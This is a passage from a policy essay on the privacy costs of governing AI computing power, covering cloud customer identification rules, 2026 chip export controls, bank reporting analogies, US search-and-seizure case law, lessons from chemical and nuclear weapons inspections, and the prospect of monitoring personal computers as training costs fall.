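- how she would pay, including a card number or cryptocurrency wallet;
- her email address and telephone number.

The provider would also have to record the network address, date and time whenever a customer used or managed her account. If the customer was a company, the checks would extend to anyone who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. The bureau decided not to require national identification numbers, which it considered unnecessary and too burdensome.

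An online shop asks for most of the items on that list, but the log-in record also tracks a customer's activity over time. If a biologist in Nairobi worked from home most nights and from a hospital once a month, the record would probably show both.

The draft would also have affected Americans, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking. Providers would have had to collect the basic information from all prospective customers and make reasonable efforts to check anyone who claimed to be American. Once a provider was satisfied that a customer was American, the remaining duties would not have applied to that account. The bureau asked the public whether providers should have to delete Americans' data, but the draft did not require deletion.

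Providers would have to keep foreign customers' records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, with no maximum. If someone used an account for ten years, the provider would keep the record of her first log-in for at least twelve. The bureau wanted the police to have time to ask for the records.

The providers would keep the files and would have to limit which employees could see them, which is safer than a central government database. But the bureau could exempt a provider that ran an approved program against abuse, and would base that decision partly on whether the provider voluntarily gave investigators evidence. Sharing customer evidence with investigators could therefore help a provider free its customers from the identity checks.

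A provider would have 15 days to report to the department any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. If the customer had rented through a foreign reseller, the report would have to reach the department within 30 days. It would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protected the finished model from theft. Providers would also have to tell the department what tools they used to detect such runs, so they would need to monitor their customers' computing to some extent. The draft left any FLOP threshold to later rules.

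This timetable would not work for a ban, because a customer who started the 12-day run on the day she signed the contract could finish before the provider's report was due. Officials would need notice before the run to stop her, as in the arrangement the UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses.

The draft also let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or restrict American cloud accounts for foreigners in a country if a significant number of people there used American cloud services for cyberattacks. The order could last up to a year and then be renewed. Law-abiding users could lose their accounts because of what other people in their country did.

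Some commenters on an earlier version doubted that the checks would work, since skilled hackers know how to avoid them. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the aim but predicted that the measures would be ineffective. The objection is serious for small accounts, because a hacker can use a stolen identity for an afternoon. It is weaker for large training runs, because a customer who spends half a million dollars has to explain where the money came from, though a government could still hide behind a front company.

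The proposal appears to have stalled. Comments closed in April 2024, and two years later the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed it as awaiting a decision. The identity checks rest on a January 2021 executive order about foreign hackers, but the duty to report training runs came from President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Even if the department revived the checks, it would need a new legal basis for the AI reports.

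### The rules of 2026

Alexander argues that Americans already tolerate more surveillance than Plan A would add, based partly on a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026). In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he writes that the Trump administration made chipmakers identify their customers and prove that those customers identify theirs. He also lists duties concerning model weights, physical security and laboratory tests. All of this has some basis in the rule, but he makes the duties sound far more general than they are.

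They are conditions for one kind of export license. Previously, the bureau presumed that it would refuse any application to sell advanced AI chips to China. Under the new rule, it will consider applications for certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case if the exporter meets the conditions. The conditions don't apply to a sale to a hospital in Ohio or a French cloud company. The bureau expected only about 100 extra applications a year.

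Alexander also gets some details wrong. The laboratory can test a sample from each shipment rather than every chip. The exporter must describe physical security at the company receiving the chips, but not at that company's customers. The condition on model weights is stricter than he suggests. If the recipient rents out the chips, it must get the bureau's authorization, not merely inform the government, before passing weights trained on them to an undisclosed user.

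He is right about customers' customers, though. The exporter must tell the government how the recipient checks the people who will use the chips remotely. It must also list any intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or whose parent company is based there. A startup in Shanghai that rents chips from a Chinese cloud company could therefore be named in an American government file even if it has never dealt with an American.

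Alexander's claim became more accurate in November, when the bureau issued a much broader rule. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data center that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. One H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Under MIRI's assumptions, that many chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days.

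Suppliers must ask a data center who its customers are. According to Katten, if the data center will not say, the supplier is treated as knowing about a prohibited use. The rule also covers customers who train models for restricted companies, so suppliers may demand to know about customers' customers, their owners and what they do with the chips, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

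A high threshold can still affect small customers. A data center has to add up what related companies rent, so it may need to ask a firm renting eight chips who its ultimate parent is. Lawyers also describe the restricted group differently. Morrison Foerster mentions companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in a restricted country, while Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies owned or controlled by individuals there. Only the second description would seem to cover a Toronto startup whose main owner lives in Shanghai.

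The November rule controls the supply of chips to data centers. The Remote Access Security Act would go further and let the Commerce Department apply export controls to the remote use of chips. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data-center company Introl. The department could then regulate the rental of chips that were already installed, without waiting for a new export.

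### What happened with banks

Banks have had to identify customers and report on them for decades. They keep records of card payments and must block payments that break sanctions. They routinely report cash transactions above $10,000 and activity they find suspicious, usually if it involves at least $5,000. Alexander jokes that his bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. This is an exaggeration, because the sanctions do not apply to every Iranian sandwich seller in California.

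According to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, American institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million currency transaction reports in fiscal year 2023. Together, these average about 70,000 reports a day.

Investigators look at only a small share of these reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2024 that law enforcement had accessed about 5% of the currency reports filed over the previous decade. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on 4% of its suspicious activity reports. That figure probably understates how many reports investigators use, because they can search the database without contacting a bank and because the institute represents large banks, which would like to file fewer reports. Tax investigators say most of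 the people they recommend for prosecution appear in such reports. The system helps catch criminals, but it does so by keeping files on millions of other people.

The database has also grown without anyone voting to expand it. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in the early 1970s, and it was still $10,000 in 2023, when the equivalent sum was more than $70,000. As a result, someone who sold a used car for cash could now be in the database. A fixed limit on computation would also catch more people over time, and probably faster.

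Banks also close the accounts of lawful customers who seem risky, a practice called de-risking. They do this because missing one money launderer can lead to a large fine, while a small charity that sends money to Syria brings in very little revenue. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with their banks. Delayed transfers were much more common than closed accounts. If a bank has filed a suspicious activity report, it is not allowed to tell the customer, who may never learn what went wrong.

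Cloud companies would have similar incentives. Under the 2024 draft, a provider could face a fine of $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and willful violators could face up to 20 years in prison. A provider that earned $40 a month from a student in Lagos would have little reason to spend an hour checking whether her electricity bill was genuine. The Bureau of Industry and Security partly anticipated this problem, and its draft would have required providers to offer some form of redress to legitimate customers who failed the checks.

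### Weak constitutional protection

The Fourth Amendment usually requires the police to get a warrant before they search someone's private papers, but it gives much less protection to records that a company holds about its customers. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents had obtained a suspect's bank records without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, because he had given the information to the bank and took the risk that the bank would pass it on. The bank had kept copies of his checks because federal law required it. Three years later, in *Smith v. Maryland*, the Court applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials.

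A cloud provider's customer files would be a lot like Miller's bank records. Congress could still protect them by statute, as it did for bank records in 1978, when it gave customers some right to challenge government requests.

The Court limited this doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from his telephone company. The justices held, by five votes to four, that the police generally needed a warrant, because the records revealed his life in detail and he could hardly avoid creating them. The majority called its decision narrow and left *Miller* in place, so a name and card number would probably remain unprotected. Years of log-in records are closer to Carpenter's, since they show roughly where and when someone worked, but lower courts have mostly refused to extend the ruling to IP addresses. The case for protecting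 the data and code that a customer stores on the rented machines is stronger, because they are content rather than records about the customer.

Lawyers now have to read *Carpenter* together with *Chatrie v. United States*, another location-data case, which the Court agreed in January 2026 to hear. To find a suspect in a Virginia robbery, police used a warrant ordering Google to search for phones that had been near the scene. A cloud provider might receive a similar demand to name everyone who rented more than a hundred chips in May.

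None of these cases would have helped most of the people in the 2024 proposal's files, because the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners abroad. Those foreigners might do better in European courts, which have been stricter about blanket record-keeping. The American precedents would matter much more under a domestic ban, because the files would then also cover Americans.

### Checking large runs or every account

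Suppose a cloud company has a million accounts, and 50 of them rent more than 760 H100s, the approximate threshold in the November rule. One possible law would require the company to identify only those 50 customers, while another would cover every account, as the 2024 draft did for foreigners. Suppose also that the checks wrongly reject 1% of lawful customers.

One of the million is a researcher who publishes under a pen name about how to trick chatbots into giving dangerous advice. She rents eight H100s for a weekend, which costs $768 at $2 an hour per chip. The chips perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/700 of what MIRI's treaty would allow.

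| | Large runs only | Every account |
|---|---|---|
| Customers identified | 50 | 1,000,000 |
| Lawful customers wrongly rejected | Probably none | About 10,000 |
| A researcher who will not give her name to anyone | Can rent the eight chips if the company allows it | Cannot rent any |
| A researcher with a pen name | Need not give her legal name | Can keep the pen name in public, but the company can link it to her |

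A researcher who publishes under a pen name might not notice a stricter identity-check law at first. Cloud companies normally ask for an email address and a means of payment already, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, so she is identifiable if she pays with her own card. But the company may not have connected the card to her publications, and it might delete her details when she leaves. The stricter law would require it to verify her name and keep it. If her employer sued her, or if hackers stole the file, she could permanently lose her anonymity.

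The anonymous researcher would lose more. She might be an engineer testing her own employer's model for a fault that it denies, or a dissident in a country that punishes research on censorship. She could pay in cryptocurrency through a company that doesn't check identities, but the stricter law would bar any such company from serving her. She would have to trust a provider with her name or give up the work. The law for large runs would affect her only if she needed hundreds of chips, and few individuals who could afford that many could stay anonymous anyway.

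The best argument for checking every customer is that people can split a large job across accounts. A developer who wanted 800 chips could open a hundred accounts and rent eight chips through each. Some bank customers similarly split their cash into deposits just under $10,000, which is a crime in the United States if they do it to avoid a report. If a cloud company checked every customer's identity, it could notice that one person had opened all hundred accounts, at least if she had used her own identity.

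A cloud company could also detect a large training run without knowing who rented the chips. Training needs fast connections between chips, and the company runs the network that provides them. It could count the chips working together, regardless of who rented them, and ask for identification only when the total passed the threshold. A developer could split the job among several companies, but the slower connections between them would make training much less efficient. Until splitting becomes practical for large models, governments can catch most big training runs on rented chips without identifying everyone who rents a few.

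## Inspecting data centers: lessons from chemical and nuclear arms control

If a government let cloud companies count the chips in large training runs, it would have to trust their figures, and under a treaty, so would foreign governments. Those governments would eventually want to send inspectors. International inspectors have visited chemical plants since 1997 and nuclear sites for much longer, and the rules that protect secrets at those sites are the obvious model for data centers.

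### What inspectors would do

Inspectors would probably start by counting the chips, which data centers keep in tall metal cabinets called racks. They could compare the serial numbers in a rack with the owner's declaration. Cameras at the doors and seals on the racks would then show whether anyone had moved chips between visits.

Inspectors could also check the cables, because training needs much faster connections between chips than answering requests does. Scher and Thiergart describe an arrangement in which 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still answer text requests efficiently, but it would be of little use in a larger training run. Inspectors could confirm that the chips are connected this way without seeing any code.

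None of these tasks requires reading a customer's files, but inspectors would see some private information by accident. For example, a screen in a university's machine room might show that a particular student was working on HIV patients' records.

| Task | What inspectors might also learn | How the owner could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Customers' names on rack labels | Cover the labels |
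| Installing cameras and seals | When each technician comes and goes | Point cameras at equipment and keep recordings on site |
| Checking cables | The network's design, which may be a trade secret | Cover unrelated equipment |
| Interviewing staff | Unreleased products, colleagues' private affairs | Agree on the subjects beforehand and have a lawyer present |
| Checking a computation | Customers' requests, training data, model weights | No reliable method yet |

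A model's weights may be the most valuable thing in a data center. An inspector couldn't learn them by looking at a rack, but she might be able to copy them if she could connect a drive to the right machine. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket.

### How chemical weapons inspectors protect secrets

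Almost every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons. Governments must declare each year which plants work with certain chemicals, according to guidance for companies from Britain's energy department, DESNZ (2016). Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit some of the plants to check. They carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society, which describes the routine visits as cooperative.

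A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in the suspect's territory. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires that the host get at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. The host can then dispute the site's boundaries, but it must let the inspectors in within 108 hours (four and a half days) of their arrival. In the meantime, every vehicle that leaves the site must be recorded.

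Once the inspectors are inside, a procedure called managed access lets the host protect whatever has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, so that inspectors learn nothing else about a company's recipes. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that it is not hiding a violation, for example by lifting part of a cover.

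The inspectors should begin with the least intrusive methods, and they may not look for unrelated information or keep any they collect by mistake. No citizen of the accusing or the accused country may serve on the team, although the accuser can send an observer. MIRI's draft treaty has no comparable rule on deleting irrelevant material, and it would put American and Chinese inspectors in the same building.

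No country had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, and none appears to have done so since, so it is unknown how well these protections work in a real dispute. The OPCW has held exercises, including one in the United States in 2001. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never asked for an inspection. An accuser might have to reveal how it got its information and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The possibility of an inspection may deter some cheating, but managed access has been practiced mainly with cooperative hosts.

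A paper from the Italian institute IAI warned that the Chemical Weapons Convention might pose the greatest risk to confidential information in the history of arms control. The record of routine visits offers some reassurance. There is no well-known case of a company losing trade secrets through one, though neither the company nor the inspectors would have much reason to publicize it. The inspectors' files also attract spies. In April 2018, Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

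Nuclear inspectors have similar powers under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that more than 140 countries have brought into force with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency drew it up after discovering in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons program from its inspectors, who had mostly visited declared sites. Countries that accept the protocol must also report certain research and manufacturing that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can usually get access with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. The protocol also allows managed access, including to protect commercial secrets. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar agency for AI, which would test data center inspections before relying on them.

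### Where the comparison breaks down

Managed access would work fairly well for counting chips. The chemical convention lets a host ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random to inspect, and a data center could do the same with racks. Suppose the owner of a data center with 1,000 racks has hidden undeclared chips in 20 of them. Inspectors who opened 100 racks they picked at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one with undeclared chips, and the other 900 racks would stay closed.

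The method works much less well for checking what the chips are doing. The host of a chemical plant inspection can log off the computers because the inspectors are there to see the tanks and pipes, but inspectors at a data center need to examine the computers themselves. A test that revealed only whether a chip was training a forbidden model would be equivalent to the restricted chemical analysis, but nobody has finished developing one that would work against a determined state.

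The chemical timetable is also too slow. Chemical weapons can leave traces in soil for years, but an operator with 108 hours could delete a model and most of the records of its training. The chips would remain, which is a good reason to concentrate on counting them. Chemical inspectors are not allowed to search people leaving a site, probably because negotiators did not worry much about anyone carrying out a useful quantity of nerve gas in a jacket. A drive holding a model would fit in one easily. There are therefore practical reasons for MIRI's draft to require access within 24 hours and allow searches of people as they leave, but technicians would lose a protection that chemical workers have.

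The greatest difference from a chemical plant is that a data center may hold the private requests of millions of people. A careless inspection of a pesticide factory may expose a company's recipe. In a data center that runs a chatbot, an inspector who opens the wrong file may read what thousands of people have asked about their illnesses and marriages. Those people would have no part in the negotiations over what to conceal from inspectors. The right to managed access belongs to the host government, which usually wants to protect its companies' secrets but may itself want to read its citizens' messages.

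Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that future AI will handle personal, corporate and state secrets, and that any workable inspection system must protect them. They also recommend placing AI hardware away from sensitive sites where possible. Governments could protect customers' privacy in a similar way by having companies train models in one building and run chatbots in another. Inspectors could then spend most of their time in the training building, where there would be no private conversations to see. Companies would dislike the cost, since they can now switch the same chips between the two jobs. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody was training models in the chatbot building, but if its outside connections were slow enough, they might do so mostly by inspecting its cables.

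Belfield suggests another way to limit what auditors see. They would send randomly chosen chips a problem to solve, and a chip that did not return a solution in time might be in use for a secret training run. The auditors would learn whether a chip was in use but nothing about what it was computing. They would then visit mainly to check that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

### What the US Constitution would require

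In September 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The company had turned up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. Bill Barlow, who ran the business, asked whether the inspector had a warrant. The inspector did not, so Barlow refused to let him in.

The Supreme Court ruled for Barlow's in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), holding that the Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes, so inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. But this kind of warrant, called an administrative warrant, is easy to get. The agency doesn't have to suspect the business of anything, as long as it shows that it chose the business according to reasonable general standards. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspection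 can still be a surprise.

Some businesses have less protection against warrantless searches. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard because junkyards belonged to a "closely regulated" industry whose owners should expect inspections. Such searches must serve a substantial government interest and be necessary for the regulation to work, and the law must make them regular and predictable enough to substitute for a warrant. A fairly new industry can qualify. The Court applied the exception to car dismantling, which it treated as a branch of the much older junk trade. In 1992, New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state constitution, but that ruling does not bind federal inspectors.

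The Court took a narrower view of the exception in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The justices held, five to four, that an owner must first have a chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. They noted that the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, saw the ruling as a significant restriction of the earlier doctrine. Google had filed a brief on the hotels' side, presumably because officials also ask internet companies for customer records. The justices did not question the city's power to make hotels keep the registers.

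Congress wrote a warrant requirement into the 1998 law that implements the chemical convention, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. Officials must first ask for the owner's consent, which can be withheld "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, they need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection. The criminal warrant requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law, so a foreign government's suspicion would not be enough by itself. The treaty lets host countries take account of their constitutions, provided they try to resolve the suspicion in some other way.

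The law also tries to keep inspections from being used for other purposes. Under the U.S. Code, an FBI agent must accompany the inspectors at most sites, but employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety agency may not, so companies need not worry that a chemical weapons inspection will turn into a pollution inspection. Unless the convention requires it, inspectors may not examine financial, personnel or research data, and samples may not go to a laboratory abroad. A law on data centers could similarly exclude tax and immigration officers and forbid inspectors to send customers' data overseas.

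It would be dangerous for an AI treaty to copy the clause that lets the U.S. president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. If China had the same right, American inspectors might never see the data centers that worried them most.

### A data center, a university and a home

A commercial data center would be in much the same position as Barlow's. If the owner refused entry, inspectors could probably get an administrative warrant to count the chips and check the cables. Congress might try to avoid the need for warrants by declaring data centers a closely regulated industry, arguing that they are as dangerous as mines, at least if they can train a superintelligence. The owners could reply that most data centers do ordinary work and, like hotels, are dangerous only when someone misuses them. The government's case would be stronger if the law covered only licensed AI facilities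 and set a regular schedule of visits.

A data center owner's consent to an inspection might not cover customers' files. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room. A customer's files on a rented machine seem more like the contents of the room than like the hotel's register. Courts have not settled how far this comparison applies, so a careful law would require a separate warrant for each customer's files.

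A private university would have similar rights, but a professor who used its cluster might not be able to stop an inspection if the university consented. The 1998 law's protection for research data would also do little for her. Chemical inspectors usually don't need a scientist's notes, but a treaty that banned some AI research might require inspectors to read them. Whether her cluster was inspected would depend on the treaty's threshold. Belfield's proposal focuses on training runs of at least 10²⁶ operations, which he thinks no academic group could afford, while MIRI's draft would cover a cluster only slightly larger than sixteen H100s.

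Homes have the strongest protection. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the U.S. Supreme Court said that searches of homes generally need a warrant even where searches of commercial property do not. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that police needed a warrant even to point a heat sensor at a house from the street. Police would therefore need a warrant to scan a house for the heat from sixteen H100s, which can draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly nine times the average consumption of an American household.

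A warrant for a home does not always require suspicion of the person who lives there, though. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Court said that housing inspectors could get warrants to enter homes based on the condition of a whole area. Congress might rely on that precedent to authorize inspections of any home with unusually high power consumption. A judge would have to decide whether searching for chips is enough like checking for bad wiring, and the criminal penalties for breaking a ban would be a good reason to decide that it isn't.

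### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission to make sure it did. The commission had few experts of its own and borrowed people and equipment from governments, particularly the United States.

In January 1999 American officials told The New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Two months later The Washington Post reported that some of them had installed the commission's remote cameras. They had also concealed antennas in the stations that relayed the pictures, and used them to intercept Iraqi military communications, apparently without the commission's knowledge. Rolf Ekéus, who led the commission until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States had also wanted information about Saddam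 Hussein's movements.

The line between inspection and espionage was not always clear. The commission itself eavesdropped to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons. Because the same Iraqi security forces guarded both the weapons secrets and Saddam, information collected for a legitimate purpose could also help someone who wanted to bomb or overthrow him. But the hidden antennas served American intelligence, and the UN had never authorized them.

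The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it for four days, and Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years. The spying was not the only cause, since Iraq had obstructed the commission from the beginning, but it showed that a complaint Iraq often made was partly true. The UN then set up a new inspection agency that employed its own staff rather than borrowing them from governments.

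An AI treaty would create the same temptation, because it would also put foreign cameras in sensitive buildings. Independent staff would help, as would letting the host's engineers take apart a random sample of the cameras before installation. MIRI's draft would make the agency less independent by requiring it to give Washington and Beijing everything it receives. The two governments would then have less need for hidden antennas, but data center owners would have good reason to see the inspectors as agents of both.

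### A chemical weapons charge for a domestic quarrel

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her best friend pregnant. In 2006 and 2007 she went to the friend's house at least 24 times and spread toxic chemicals on the car door, the mailbox and the doorknob. The friend noticed the chemicals almost every time, and her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water.

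The local police did little, but postal inspectors put up cameras and caught Bond. Federal prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with using a chemical weapon, the latter under the same 1998 law that regulates inspections. The law defines a chemical weapon so broadly that it seems to include any chemical that can harm a person or an animal, unless the owner has a peaceful purpose. Bond pleaded guilty, kept her right to appeal and received a six-year prison sentence.

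All nine justices sided with her in *Bond v. United States* (2014), about seven years after she was charged. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that preventing chemical warfare did not require the federal government to "reach into the kitchen cupboard". He noted that, on the prosecutors' reading, a parent who thought of killing the family's goldfish with vinegar would possess a chemical weapon. The Court ruled that the law did not cover an ordinary local assault because Congress had not clearly said it did.

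This protection is limited. Three justices thought the law did cover Bond's conduct and would have ruled for her on constitutional grounds instead. Congress could also pass a law with an explicitly wider reach, and the majority did not decide whether the Constitution would allow that.

The rules that keep pollution inspectors out of chemical plants could not have helped Bond, because her prosecution relied on a broad definition, not an inspection. The American superintelligence bill defines "precursor characteristics" in similarly broad terms, and its penalties are heavy. A prosecutor might use it against an engineer who took her employer's code after a quarrel, when an ordinary theft charge would do. Congress could make this less likely by limiting the crime to people who knowingly train a model above a stated number of operations.

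## Monitoring personal computers: falling training costs and Apple's scanning plan

Inspectors can concentrate on data centers because training a dangerous model currently takes far more chips than anyone keeps at home. But as training gets cheaper, a ban that covers only large clusters today might have to cover small offices in a few years, and gaming computers after that. No government scans personal computers for AI training. The closest precedent is Apple's plan to scan photos on its customers' phones, which the company announced in 2021 and never launched.

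### How fast the limit would shrink

MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep people from training ever better models on unmonitored chips, governments would therefore have to cut the cap by two-thirds each year. It would fall to about 5 H100s after one year and 1.8 after two, and would reach a single H100 after about two and a half years (log 16 ÷ log 3).

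The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and most newer estimates are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about 6 times, or about 9 for only the models with the best algorithms. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an estimate of about 20 times over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

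The table shows what some of these rates would mean for the cap. The last column assumes, for illustration, that a top gaming card does a fifth of the work of an H100.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Whose figure | Cap reaches one H100 | Cap reaches one gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 4 years | 6.3 years |
| 3× | Scher and colleagues | 2.5 years | 4 years |
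| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 20× | MIRI's later estimate | 11 months | 1.5 years |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's range | 8 months | 1.1 years |

These estimates are weak because researchers often don't know how much computation a company used, and the tests they use to compare models go out of date quickly. Epoch AI found published error bars ranging from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

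Small machines may also benefit less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two innovations that help more at larger scales could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations, but 26 times as efficient at 30 times that scale. Someone with one gaming card would gain less from such a discovery than a company with a data center. The same research implies progress of only about 2.2× a year at 10²³ operations, a scale that MIRI's draft would monitor, though that figure is extrapolated from experiments at least 100,000 times smaller.

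Other kinds of progress suit small machines well. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% of the computation to train. Under a ban, people could still distill existing models. The results wouldn't surpass today's best models, but they would reproduce today's abilities with much less computation.

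### Watching researchers so as not to watch computers

Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, even if these became powerful enough to be dangerous, and say that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". This is one of their main reasons for restricting research. AI researchers would be interviewed and have files kept on them partly so that governments could leave everyone else's computers alone.

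By the number of people affected, this is a good trade, because it means monitoring perhaps tens of thousands of people instead of billions. But it works only if the research ban is effective. MIRI has guessed that if 500 leading researchers stopped work, progress would fall to about a third of its current rate. The cap would then reach one H100 after about seven and a half years if we start from a threefold yearly fall, or 3.6 years if we start from Epoch AI's tenfold fall. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, so it would need a much more thorough research ban or would eventually face the choice it hoped to avoid.

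Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would lower a safe cap of sixteen H100s to about two, and governments might have little warning.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers how governments could respond if people learned to train dangerous models on many small clusters linked over the internet. They could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the cap, which would make the search for chips more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers or intelligence agencies to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. Providers could do this without reading anyone's files, but they would have to examine the traffic of all their customers, including a photographer who backs up her work every night. Barnett concedes that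 a competent developer might disguise the pattern.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks that controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He does not propose searching people's homes. He advises acting before that becomes possible, for example by discouraging sales of AI chips to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead. This would keep the hardware in a few large buildings, but a researcher who now owns her machine would become a cloud company's customer, with an account and a log-in record.

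A leak of a frontier model could also bring private machines under a ban, because a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. Barnett argues that if the model was dangerous, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, and nobody knows how to verify that every copy of a model is gone.

### Phones and laptops under Plan A

Plan A's designers estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, according to Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Nobody could enlist that many in secret. Small chips also work badly together over the internet. The largest decentralized training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, even though it used dedicated AI chips.

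This is reassuring about the next few years. But if the estimate assumes today's training methods, the share of devices needed will shrink as those methods improve. If the computing power required fell threefold each year, training the same model would take only about one device in a thousand after four years. Plan A would also require companies to publish their methods, so hobbyists and criminals would learn of each improvement. MIRI's ban on publication would restrict free speech much more, but it would probably protect personal computers from monitoring for longer.

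Alexander discusses a different danger, that economic growth will increase the number of devices. If production seemed likely to roughly double, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, governments might limit it with tradable permits. They could also have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that the chips could not train AI. Alexander writes that nobody would need a license for a laptop, although buyers might have to pay a tax.

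A tax on chips would require no surveillance. Redesigning them is more troubling, because graphics and AI rely on much of the same arithmetic. A chip that could run graphics but not train AI would have to either lack some feature that training needs or monitor what its owner was doing. Nvidia tried monitoring in 2021, when it sold gaming cards that slowed down if they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The company soon released a test version of its own software that accidentally removed the limit on one card, and by 2022 miners had programs that removed it completely. The cards did not report anyone, so their owners lost some control over their property but no privacy. After a failure like that, a government enforcing a ban might want the next version to send reports.

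### The case for watching everyone

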